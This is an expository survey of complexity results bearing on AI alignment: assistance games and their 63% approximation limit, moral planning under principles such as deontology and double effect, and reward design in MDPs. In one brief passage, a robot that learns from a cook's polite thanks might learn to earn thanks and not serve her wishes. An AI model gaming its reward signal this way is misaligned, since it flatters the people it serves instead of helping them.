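Any choice of k sets gives a pair of policies in which the assistant answers each signal with one of the sets, and the person sends the signal for a set that contains her element, if there is one. The pair's average reward equals the share of elements that the k sets cover. Conversely, an assistant that receives only k signals can use at most k sets, and it earns nothing on elements outside them. Random responses don't help, because some fixed response to each signal does at least as well on average. A pair of policies that earned 90% of the best possible reward would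 therefore give k sets that cover at least 90% as many elements as the best k sets.

### Where the 63% comes from

*Lecture 2* (Panigrahi and Kell, 2017) gives a short proof that the greedy method always reaches at least 63% of the optimum. At any point, the best k sets together contain enough new elements to make up the shortfall, so at least one of them makes up 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum is missing. This bound is 25% when k = 2 and about 35% when k = 10, and it rises toward 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

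No fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the optimum for every k unless P = NP. Feige (1998) proved this in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* by showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of collection. In one kind, some k sets cover everything without overlapping. In the other, the sets overlap roughly as randomly drawn sets would, and no k of them cover much more than 63%. For example, if each of ten sets contains a random tenth of the elements, all ten miss any given element with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so together they cover about 65% on average. An algorithm that always reached 70% of the optimum could tell the two kinds apart.

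Choosing sets carefully helps surprisingly little on collections like these. Feige's survey *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* considers the case where all the sets have the same size, every element belongs to the same number of sets, and k sets would be just enough to cover everything without overlap. Picking k sets at random then covers about 63% of the elements on average.

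The reduction extends this limit to assistance games. Finding a pair of policies guaranteed to achieve more than 63% of the optimum is NP-hard, even if both players know exactly how often each preference occurs and have nothing to learn.

For players who learn as they go, the theorem holds unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes/no problems with a fast algorithm that may make random choices, never answers "yes" wrongly, and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. P = NP would imply RP = NP, so the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

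The proof adapts an argument by Kapralov, Post and Vondrák (2012), in *Online submodular welfare maximization*. Suppose fast learning algorithms could get close to 70% of the best reward after a reasonable number of rounds. We could then turn one of Feige's collections into a game, draw preferences at random, run the algorithms and calculate the exact average reward of every pair of policies they used. If some k sets cover everything, there is a fair chance that one of these pairs scores above 67%, which no pair can do if the collection is of the other kind. We would therefore never give a false "yes" if we answered "yes" only after finding such a pair.

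Kapralov and colleagues studied a different problem, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go to one of several people. The limit there is 50%, because each decision is final and nobody knows what will arrive next. In the repeated assistance game, players can change their policies after a bad round, so their initial ignorance doesn't lower the limit in the long run.

*Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (Manurangsi, 2019) showed that beating the 63% limit takes about as long as trying every combination of k sets, assuming a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis. Computer-checked proofs refuted the original hypothesis in October 2026, and the stronger version fails with it, so the paper's proof no longer shows how slow a better algorithm must be. The refutation does not affect the 63% limit itself.

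Trying every combination is practical if the person has only a few signals. With 3 signals and 100 possible responses, the assistant has a million policies, and it is easy to work out the person's best signals for each one. With 20 signals, it has 10⁴⁰ policies. The problem is also easy if the cook can name the dish, since the robot can then look up the right tray. It is hard only when there are many signals and either there are too few to give every preference its own or they take effort to use. These conditions seem to fit someone whose wishes are too detailed to spell out each time better than someone who knows what she wants and can say so in a sentence.

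### Diminishing returns

Efficient algorithms can reach 63% because assistance games have diminishing returns. A function f of sets is submodular if, whenever S contains S′ and x is in neither,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≤ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′).

Adding x to a larger set helps no more than adding it to a smaller one. For example, tray B serves three dishes by itself, but it adds only dish 5 if the robot already uses tray A.

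Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a structure, including games where the person's action matters in its own right. They represent an assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each of which matches one of the person's actions with a response. For a preference θ, the value of a set S is

V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ) over the pairs (a_H, a_A) in S,

because the person can choose whichever pair is best for her. A new pair helps only if it beats the best pair already there, so its contribution can only shrink as the set grows.

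The robot can have only one response to each of the person's actions, which makes the greedy method less reliable. Suppose the cook can open the pantry, which holds rice for curry and stock for soup, or the cupboard, which holds only rice. The robot then fetches something from whichever she opened. A greedy method might first decide that the robot will fetch rice when she opens the pantry. Since the cupboard holds only rice, the robot can then help only with curry. Fetching stock from the pantry and rice from the cupboard would cover both dishes.

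The solution uses a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023). It first allows fractional policies, such as 60% rice and 40% stock for the same signal. This makes every local optimum a global one, so standard methods can solve the problem quickly. It then picks one response to each signal at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

The method can lose reward in the random step. Suppose there are ten signals, and each gives 10% of its weight to a response that suits curry. In the fractional problem, curry counts as fully served, but if the method picks each response independently, there is a 35% chance that no signal leads to a suitable one. On average, the random step loses at most a fraction 1/e of the value, so the result is again at least 63%.

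### Learning to coordinate

This method finds policies for both players at once, but in the repeated game each player must choose separately. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the person run the planning algorithm and follow her half of its current plan. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her actions. After one knock, for example, it tries different trays and favours those that have recently earned high rewards in that case. The assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives.

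The assistant has to relearn its responses whenever the plan changes. The total regret is therefore at most the planner's own regret plus the regret from relearning, apart from a negligible term. To limit relearning, the planner changes its plan only about √T times in T rounds. Having to follow p successive plans adds regret of about √(pT), which is about T^(3/4) when p = √T.

If the players can coordinate before the game, regret falls to about T^(1/2). They must agree on a random sequence of actions that the person will use to announce a new plan, and on a code the person will use to give the assistant its part. In the tray example with a million rounds, the announcement takes 40 signals and the code takes 4 more. The chance that the 40-signal sequence ever occurs by accident is about one in a million. Each change of plan then takes 44 rounds to communicate in full. It is an open question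 whether players can achieve T^(1/2) regret without coordinating beforehand.

Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and T^(1/2) is 1,000. But the full bounds contain factors that grow with the number of actions. If each player has 10 actions, the slower bound is roughly 100 × T^(3/4), even without its logarithmic factor. This exceeds T, the largest possible loss, until T reaches 100 million rounds. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it gives no useful guarantee for a household robot.

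The paper describes the T^(1/2) rate as optimal, apart from logarithmic factors, but its argument establishes this only for α = 1, not for the 63% target. The argument uses a game in which the person has only one action, so the assistant must learn from experience which of two almost equally common preferences is more frequent. No method can avoid regret of order √T in that game when the assistant is compared with the best possible performance (α = 1). But an assistant that guesses at random is right half the time, which is almost as good as the best possible performance and well above 63% of it.

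### Preferences that react to the past

These guarantees fail if preferences can depend on the players' past actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when an adversary studies those actions before choosing each preference, regret can grow in proportion to T, however much computing power the players have.

In an example with three dishes and two signals, a robot earns a reward of 1 only if it guesses the dish. The rarest dish comes up on at most a third of evenings, so a pair of policies chosen in hindsight to ignore it would have been right at least two-thirds of the time.

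During play, however, the adversary can always find a dish that the robot will guess correctly at most half the time. To beat that for a given dish, the players need a signal that the robot interprets as that dish with probability above one half. Each signal can do this for only one dish, so with two signals, at least one of the three dishes lacks such a signal. By always choosing a dish that lacks one, the adversary causes an average loss of at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round. With 10 signals and at least 11 preferences, the guaranteed loss rises to about 0.41 per round.

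The proof relies on the players making their random choices separately. If they could secretly draw lots together each evening to decide which dish to ignore, the robot would guess each dish correctly two-thirds of the time.

Real people's preferences change in response to past events, even though people aren't trying to defeat the robot. A cook who made curry yesterday because the robot brought rice may not want it again today. The efficient algorithms come with no guarantee for her, but the adversary's success doesn't show that she is hard to help.

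### What the model leaves out

Each round consists of one action and one response, so the model doesn't cover a long task with a single goal, such as cooking a whole dinner. It also assumes that the assistant has no private information, so it doesn't cover a robot that has noticed the milk is off when the cook hasn't. The cook would then have to learn from the robot's actions too. The paper leaves both cases for future work.

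The person must also follow her part of the algorithm, which requires repeatedly sampling from a complicated probability distribution, and a cook won't do this in her head. If she follows steady habits instead, the assistant can still learn the best responses to them, but the habits may be poor, and the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

A more basic assumption is that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. Value alignment is difficult in large part because nobody can give the system that reward. A robot that learned from the cook's polite thanks, for example, might learn to earn thanks rather than to do what the cook wants.

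The usefulness of the 63% guarantee also depends on which outcome is assigned a reward of zero. Suppose a reward of 0 means serving peanuts to an allergic guest, 0.9 means doing nothing and 1 means perfect help. Doing nothing then earns at least 90% of the best possible reward, so a robot that only just meets the 63% guarantee is much worse than no robot.

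## Exact proofs: planning by moral rules and consequences

Even if a robot has an exact description of what people want, computing what to do can still be hard. In planning under moral rules, the robot is given a criterion, such as a list of forbidden actions or a score for every outcome, and must either find actions that meet it or judge whether a proposed plan does.

### Classical planning

In classical planning, the planner can see everything and every action has a predictable effect. A planning task consists of variables (such as whether the hob is on), actions with preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, a result that *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) credits to Bylander.

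The difficulty arises because a short task description can encode a very long calculation. The variables can represent a computer's memory, and the actions can represent the steps of its program. Even simple rules can force a plan to be very long. Suppose a robot faces 30 switches, all off. It can flip the first at any time, but it can flip any other only when the switch just before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. To end with only the last switch on, the robot needs 1,073,741,823 flips.

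Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) argue that knowing whether such plans exist matters little, because nobody could write them down, so they study plans of limited size instead. With a modest limit on the number of steps, classical planning falls from PSPACE to NP, because anyone can check a short plan by going through it.

### Six moral principles

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) added moral values to classical planning in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They gave each action and fact a number, with negative numbers for bad ones. The value of an outcome is the sum of the numbers for all the facts that hold at the end. They defined six moral principles and proved how hard it is to judge a given plan by each.

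The test cases are two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of judging a plan |
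|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it has a negative value | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome has a higher value | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping steps, in any combination, would not prevent any harm that holds at the end | No | No | coNP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any harm that holds at the end | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
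| No instrumental harm | No harm that holds at the end is a means to the goal | Yes | No | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | No action is bad, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the outcome's value is positive | Yes | No | coNP-complete |

Asimov's law, from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, also forbids harm through inaction. In both dilemmas it forbids doing nothing as well, because some other plan would have prevented each death, and this leaves no permissible plan.

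The difficulty of judging a plan depends mainly on how many alternatives the judge must consider. Deontology requires none, do-no-harm requires every shortened version of the plan, and utilitarianism and Asimov's law require every possible plan. Rules are therefore not always easier to check than outcomes. Asimov's law is a rule, but it is one of the two hardest principles here. The last condition of double effect concerns only the outcome, but the judge can check it by running through the plan and adding up the values.

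### Judging a cup of tea

The proof for utilitarianism is a reduction from classical planning. Suppose we want to know whether a robot can reach the cake at the back of a packed larder by sliding crates around.

1. Keep all the variables and actions of the larder problem, and give them a moral value of 0.
2. Add an action that is always possible, making tea. Having tea is worth 1.
3. Add an action that is possible only once the robot has reached the cake, serving it. Having cake is also worth 1.
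4. Ask whether the plan "make tea" is permissible under utilitarianism.

If the robot can reach the cake, it could serve both and achieve a value of 2, so making only tea is impermissible. If it can't, 1 is the best possible value and the plan is permissible. The same construction works for any planning task, so a fast way to judge such one-step plans would also give a fast way to solve any planning task.

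Unlike the hardness proof for hidden goals, this proof does not depend on tiny differences in value. If the cake were worth a million, it would be just as hard to tell whether making tea achieves even 1% of the best possible value.

### Tracing harm

The do-no-harm principle is harder to apply than it looks, even though the judge only has to ask what would have happened without certain steps. Suppose the robot puts peanut oil in the dressing and peanuts in the sauce, and an allergic guest falls ill. Skipping just one of these steps would not have prevented the illness, so a judge who tests the steps one by one will conclude that neither caused it. Lindner and colleagues therefore require a test of every combination of steps, and a plan with 40 steps has about 1.1 trillion combinations.

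The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a plan. Each of the first steps sets one variable to true, so choosing which of them to skip can produce any combination of values. The next steps remove a harm if the values satisfy every constraint, and the final step brings the harm back. Skipping steps could therefore have avoided the harm only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The test for instrumental harm has the same structure, but the judge deletes effects instead of whole actions. Lindner and colleagues explain why deleting every occurrence of an effect at once isn't enough. If a plan includes two presses of a light switch, removing both doesn't change whether the light ends up on, but removing only one does.

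### Finding a permissible plan

These results are about judging an existing plan. Finding one can be much harder. Under deontology, judging a plan takes one pass through it to check for forbidden actions. A planner can exclude those actions from the start, but choosing among the rest is still an ordinary planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

Under all six principles, finding a permissible plan that reaches the goal is at least as hard as classical planning, because the first five principles permit everything if every moral value is zero, and double effect does too once the goal has a positive value. Without a goal, the task can become trivial, because doing nothing always satisfies do-no-harm. Benninger's *Moral Planning* (2018) describes and evaluates several ways to generate do-no-harm plans that achieve something.

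Most of these principles consider only the harm that remains at the end. They therefore permit a robot to scald the cook and then treat the burn, unless the modeller adds a permanent fact recording the burn. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) instead expresses values in linear temporal logic. This logic has operators such as "always" and "until", so it can state that a hot pan must never be within a toddler's reach. Stenseke reports that deciding whether a formula of this logic can be true is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which operators the formula uses.

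### Three theories as computational problems

Stenseke's survey covers a much wider range of problems. It treats consequentialists as agents that predict and compare outcomes, deontologists as agents that follow rules, and virtuous agents as learners.

For consequentialism, Stenseke first assumes that an oracle gives the value of any outcome on request. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes n questions. If the agent can combine actions, four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. Twenty actions give about a million, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸ with order. If the actions' values interact, every algorithm must ask about every combination, whether or not P = NP, because any combination it skips might be the best.

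This argument assumes that the value of one combination reveals nothing about the value of another, which seems a strange assumption about ethics. If the values of individual actions add up, the agent can take every action with a positive value and finish in n steps. But fairly simple interactions between actions can make the problem hard again. Suppose a robot draws up a guest list on which each guest adds 1 point and each pair of enemies subtracts 2. It can reach 300 points only if there are 300 people with no enemies among them, so this is the clique problem in another form.

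Without an oracle, the agent must also predict what its actions will cause. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a diagram of linked probabilities, are a standard tool for this. Both exact and approximate inference in them are NP-hard in general, but exact inference takes polynomial time in a simple chain of causes.

Stenseke's deontological problems range from very easy to undecidable. One version of the Golden Rule forbids an agent from doing anything it would not want others to do to it. With 50 possible actions and 20 preferences, applying this rule takes 1,000 checks. A second version considers the preferences of everyone affected, which takes 100,000 checks for 100 people. Both versions are fast to check, but the second assumes that the agent already knows how each action affects each person's preferences.

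The aim of more ambitious theories is to find rules that everyone could accept. Stenseke models these rules as equilibria of a game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding an equilibrium that gives the players the highest total payoff is NP-hard. If the players can respond to shared signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, finding some equilibrium is easy, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in many large games. For logics of obligation, satisfiability is undecidable in one that includes statements about agents bringing things about, but tractable in a much less expressive one.

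For virtue ethics, Stenseke analyses only the ability to learn from examples. Suppose that whether an act is brave depends on 30 yes/no features, and that the correct rule is a list of features that must be present or absent. There are 3³⁰ such rules. A standard formula for the number of examples that is enough is

n = (1/ε) · ln(|H| / δ),

where |H| is the number of possible rules, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With both set at 5%, about 720 labelled examples are enough. If an act can also be brave by satisfying a second list instead of the first, fewer than 1,400 are enough, but finding two lists that fit the examples is NP-hard. If bravery could follow any pattern at all, the formula gives about 15 billion examples, more than the number of possible situations.

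### The same theory in different classes

Reynolds's earlier paper *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005) defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three theories and calculated how long each condition takes to check. The condition for hedonism was the easiest to check, while those for consequentialism and deontology had equivalent complexity. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, checking either of the latter two took exponential time in the worst case.

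This appears to conflict with the finding by Lindner and colleagues that deontology is easy and utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, but the two analyses formalize the theories differently. In the model of Lindner and colleagues, someone has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral, so most of the moral evaluation is done before the judge begins. Stenseke makes a similar point about rules of the form "in situation X, do Y". Following them takes almost no time if the agent has stored the right action for every situation, but somebody must first work out those actions, and the agent must recognize which situation it is in. Each complexity result therefore applies to a particular formalization of a theory, and it seems misleading to call deontology itself easy or hard.

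### Running costs in a simulation

Stenseke and Balkenius measured this trade-off in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022). Their simulated world had ten situations, each with several actions whose values were random numbers between −40 and +40. The algorithms did not know these values in advance. Each made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted the computing steps.

The first algorithm tried every action in a situation, then compared all the recorded values each time the situation recurred. The second repeated any action it had found to have a positive value, which was much faster but gave worse results. The third also tried every action, but then stored the best one as a rule. It reached the same optimal values as the first with one-twentieth of the computation.

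The saving is real, but the set-up guaranteed it, because each situation came up 30 times on average and its best action never changed. A stored answer would save nothing in a situation the agent had never met. The first and third algorithms also learned by trying every action, including the worst ones. Stenseke and Balkenius note that this makes sense only if no action has devastating consequences.

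### A standard of rightness or a decision procedure

Assuming P ≠ NP, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a machine that acts perfectly on a small problem, such as a kitchen with four options. Stenseke accepts that small inputs cause no difficulty.

The conclusion also depends on reading each theory as demanding exact answers. Stenseke chose this reading partly because the moral ideal prescribes exact answers and partly because anyone who accepts approximate ones must explain how close is close enough. But many moral views require only that an action be permissible, and a fixed threshold can be easy to check, as the last condition of double effect shows.

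Consequentialists can reply more generally that a moral theory can supply a standard of rightness, which determines what makes an action right, without supplying a decision procedure, a method for choosing actions. For example, defining the best chess move as the one that leads to the best result against perfect play is a good definition, although in most positions no player can apply it. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. Stenseke notes that many consequentialists recommend rules as a decision procedure because people lack the time and information to compare outcomes.

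This reply seems right but incomplete. A proof that a standard is hard to apply doesn't show that the standard is wrong, but engineers also need a procedure, and they can't always use the standard to check the procedure's results. In the tea example, even judging the robot's choice requires solving the larder problem. Stenseke also points out that an agent might do better by one theory's standard if it followed another theory's procedure, which raises the question of how to choose between procedures. Finding the best one could be as hard as the original problem, but comparing three candidates on a thousand simulated dinners is easier and may be enough to show that one is much better than the others.

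### The moral tractability thesis

Stenseke proposes the moral tractability thesis, which states that computational tractability constrains moral behaviour, problem-solving and cognition. The thesis extends a more general claim about human cognition to morality. It counts a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, or if the time it takes grows explosively only with a part of the input that stays small.

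Judging harm can work this way. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, but only ten of them can affect, directly or indirectly, whether a guest comes to harm. The judge then needs to test only the combinations of those ten steps. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the plan, which take about a million steps to simulate.

Stenseke wants to use the thesis partly as a test of moral theories. A theory meant to guide someone's actions should not require calculations that the person can't perform. This is a reasonable requirement for decision procedures, but defenders of a standard of rightness can accept it without changing their standard. The requirement also makes the demands of morality depend on the agent. A data centre can compare far more outcomes than a cook can, so it might be able to follow a theory that the cook can't.

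Another use is to distinguish wrongdoing from a lack of time, memory or knowledge when someone acts badly. Worst-case results could easily mislead here. Avoiding harm may be intractable in general, but this doesn't excuse a robot that served peanuts to a guest it knew was allergic, because that case was easy.

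## Exact and approximate proofs: designing a reward function

A planner can work directly from moral rules, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward function, because it learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Even a designer who knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable must find a reward function that produces it.

How hard it is to design a reward function depends on what the designer is free to change. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) presents polynomial-time algorithms for the case where any suitable reward will do. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a rough approximation is NP-hard to find when the designer must change an existing reward as little as possible.

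### From acceptable policies to a reward

Abel and colleagues assume that the designer knows the environment completely, including every transition probability. The designer describes the task as one of the following:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

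The algorithm must either return a reward function that matches the description or report that none exists. If the description is a set of acceptable policies, they must usually all tie for the highest value, and every other policy must have a lower value. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier.

For a given policy, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's value is then

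V = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a).

The designer can calculate ρ from the environment, so the only unknowns are the rewards R(s, a). Requiring one policy to be worth more than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can solve a system of such inequalities in polynomial time. The program requires the acceptable policies to have equal value and maximizes the margin between them and the others. If the largest possible margin is zero, no reward function meets these conditions.

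Comparing the acceptable policies with all the others would take too long. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. In this environment, each policy differs from 30 others in exactly one state, so a set of two acceptable policies needs at most 60 comparisons.

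This is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. Suppose every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one.

1. Start from an acceptable policy and improve it step by step. The path can't leave the acceptable set, because its first step outside would land on a fringe policy, which is worse. So some optimal policy is acceptable.
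2. Now start from any unacceptable policy and move to that optimal policy. The last policy on the path before it enters the acceptable set for good is in the fringe.
3. The starting policy is no better than this fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable policy. So the starting policy is worse than all of them too.

### A task that no reward can express

Suppose a robot cooks lunch and dinner in turn, forever, and serves either rice or bread at each meal. The goal is variety, so the robot may serve rice at lunch and bread at dinner, or the reverse, but not the same food at both meals.

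No Markov reward can express a preference for eating different foods at lunch and dinner. "Rice, then bread" must earn more than "rice, then rice". The lunches are identical, so bread at dinner must earn more than rice at dinner. But "bread, then rice" must also earn more than "bread, then bread", so rice at dinner must earn more than bread at dinner. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example and show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't solve the problem. They also give the example of a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

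Some tasks have no suitable reward function only because the acceptable policies must tie. Suppose the cook wants rice at least once a day. For the three acceptable policies to tie, rice and bread must be worth the same at each meal, but then bread twice a day ties with them too. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for rice and 0 for bread is enough.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents the impossibility result as a limitation of using Markov rewards to represent goals. This limitation depends heavily on how the designer describes the state. If the state at dinner records what the robot served at lunch, a reward for serving something different solves the variety problem, but requires more states.

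To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Matches became rarer as the sets grew larger or the policies in them more varied. The problem therefore also arises outside contrived examples. But people's requirements are not random sets of policies, so these results give little indication of how often a real designer would run into it.

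### Several rewards at once

Another solution is to use several rewards and set a minimum total for each. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) calls a policy feasible if its total for every reward reaches the minimum. In the rice-and-bread example with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the first reward is 1 for rice and 0 for bread, and the second is −1 for rice and 0 for bread. Serving rice at every meal gives a total of 10 for the first reward, serving it once a day gives 4.7 or 5.3, and never serving it gives 0. The totals for the second reward are the negatives of these. A minimum of 2 for the first reward rules out never serving rice, and a minimum of −8 for the second rules out serving it at every meal, so together they permit exactly the policies the cook wants.

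Miura proves that this approach works for every set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. Each deterministic policy is a corner of the region of achievable ρ values, and a flat cut can always remove one corner without touching the others. One reward per unacceptable policy is therefore enough, though this could mean a million rewards in the environment with 10 states. Fewer are often enough, but Miura leaves open how hard it is to determine how many are needed.

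The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that make random choices. A robot that tosses a coin before each meal serves rice at half the lunches and half the dinners. Averaging the frequencies of the two acceptable policies gives the same numbers, so the robot meets any minimums that both policies meet, even though it serves the same food twice on half of all days.

### Restrictions and hidden costs

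The linear program must be able to use fractional rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1 and the designer specifies which policies must outperform which others. The proof translates a 3-SAT problem into an environment with a single choice, where each action leads at random to one of several final states.

Each variable has one final state for "true" and one for "false", and each state's reward must be 0 or 1. An action that leads to either state with equal probability must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1. For each clause, an action that leads at random to the state for one of its three conditions must be better than a guaranteed 0, so at least one condition must hold. If fractional rewards were allowed, the designer could give all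 these states 0.5 and meet every requirement without finding truth values that satisfy the clauses.

Two environments may also each have a suitable reward without there being a single reward that works in both. Suppose a robot should press the green button in the kitchen and the red one in the dining room. In one house, green means "stay here" and red means "go to the other room", so the robot ends up in the kitchen. In another house, the buttons' effects are swapped, so it ends up in the dining room. If the reward depends only on the room, it must favour the kitchen in the first house and the dining room in the second. The algorithm can detect such conflicts in polynomial time by combining the constraints from all the environments, but only if the designer knows what those environments are.

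The main qualification is that the input includes the designer's list of policies, which can be very long. A complete ordering of the policies for 10 states and 4 actions has 1,048,576 entries. The paper's bound on the running time grows with the cube of that number, to about 10¹⁸ steps, or 36 years at a billion steps per second.

A set of acceptable policies can also be large. If one of the four actions is forbidden in each of the ten states, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies are still acceptable. Listing the ten forbidden actions would be much easier, and Banihashem and colleagues start from a description of this kind.

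### Changing a reward as cheaply as possible

In this problem, the agent already has a reward function R̄, but some of the actions it encourages are unacceptable. The designer specifies the admissible actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only these actions in the states it can reach. Changing R̄ has a cost, for example because the designer has to pay the agent to behave differently. The cost is the distance ‖R̄ − R‖ between the old and new rewards, so changing one entry by 3 and another by 4 costs 5.

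The designer chooses R to minimize

max [ ‖R̄ − R‖ − λ · score(π, R̄) ],

where the maximum is over all policies π whose score under R is less than ε below the best possible. Every one of these near-optimal policies must be admissible. The score is a policy's discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The number λ determines how much the designer cares about performance under the original reward. The maximum is there because the agent might settle on any near-optimal policy, including the worst one for the designer.

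Banihashem and colleagues prove hardness even for λ = 0, when only the cost of the change matters. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with a solution that costs at most ξ from problems in which every solution costs more than

ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. As p approaches 0, the factor approaches the square root of |S| · |A|, which is 100 if |S| · |A| is 10,000. By comparison, efficient algorithms for the repeated assistance game can always reach about 63% of the best reward.

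### Covering guests with dishes

The proof starts from another buffet problem. There are 3k guests, and each dish suits exactly three of them. The problem of deciding whether some k dishes are enough for everybody is NP-complete. Banihashem and colleagues turn it into a reward design problem, which can be described like this:

1. The robot goes to a random guest or, occasionally, to a special control state.
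2. With a guest, it can serve any dish that suits that guest. It can also serve nothing, which is inadmissible.
3. Serving a dish leads to a state for that dish, which all the guests share and where the reward is initially 0. Serving a guest beats serving nothing by the required margin only if the designer raises the reward for one of that guest's dishes to about 1.
4. In the control state, an inadmissible action leads to a random dish. If the rewards for all the dishes add up to noticeably more than k, this action becomes too attractive.

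If k dishes are enough, the designer can raise the reward for each of them to 1, which changes the reward function by a Euclidean distance of √k. Otherwise, any set of dish rewards either adds up to too much or leaves some guest without a well-rewarded dish. The designer then has to change rewards elsewhere, and the proof makes the distance large by including many copies of the other relevant states. Changing a reward by 0.1 in each of 10,000 copies gives a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The dish states have no copies, so the distance from raising their rewards stays small.

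The proof needs a huge number of copies to get close to the square-root factor. For p = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it turns even a buffet with six guests and three dishes into an MDP with more than 10⁵⁷ state-action pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that problems with 10,000 pairs are this hard to approximate.

### Easier cases and a local search

The same paper gives an efficient method for the related problem of making the agent follow one particular policy. The method's cost exceeds the minimum by at most an amount that depends on ε and on how often the agent visits each state.

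The original problem is also easy if actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. For example, suppose there is only one state, where walking on the grass earns 10 and taking the path earns 6. Only the path is admissible, and ε is 0.1. The smallest change that works is to lower the reward for the grass to 7.95 and raise the reward for the path to 8.05, which puts the new rewards at a Euclidean distance of 2.9 from the original ones. Lowering only the reward for the grass would put them at a distance of 4.1.

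For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues designed a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that does best under the original reward and estimates how much the reward would have to change to make the agent follow it. It then rules out one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains and checks whether the objective has improved. It repeats this until no such change helps.

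They tested the search on three small grids. The agent had to keep away from a cliff edge in the first, avoid an action that an attacker might exploit in the second, and stay off the grass in the third. The table gives the value of the objective with λ = 1, and lower is better. The "smallest sacrifice" method picks an admissible policy that minimizes the largest amount the agent must give up in any one state.

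| Grid | Best admissible policy | Smallest sacrifice | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Exploitable action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The local search did at least as well as the alternatives on every grid, but it can't do worse than the method in the first column because it starts from that method's solution. The experiments don't show how close it came to the true optimum. A small change to the reward function can lead to admissible but poor behaviour. On the cliff grid, for example, the smallest-sacrifice method produced an agent that moved back and forth between two squares and never reached the goal.

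### Paying an agent with its own goals

Economists study a similar problem, in which a "principal" offers rewards to an "agent" who has different interests. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app that wants drivers to report incidents or try unfamiliar roads. The app has a fixed budget for bonuses, and each driver maximizes his own reward plus the bonuses.

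This is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose a driver ends up in one of three districts at random, and the app can promise bonuses totalling 10. In the first district, a detour costs the driver 6 and is worth 9 to the app. In each of the other two, it costs 5 and is worth 7. The first detour is the best value for money, but paying for it leaves only 4, too little for another. The app should pay for the other two detours, which are worth 14 together.

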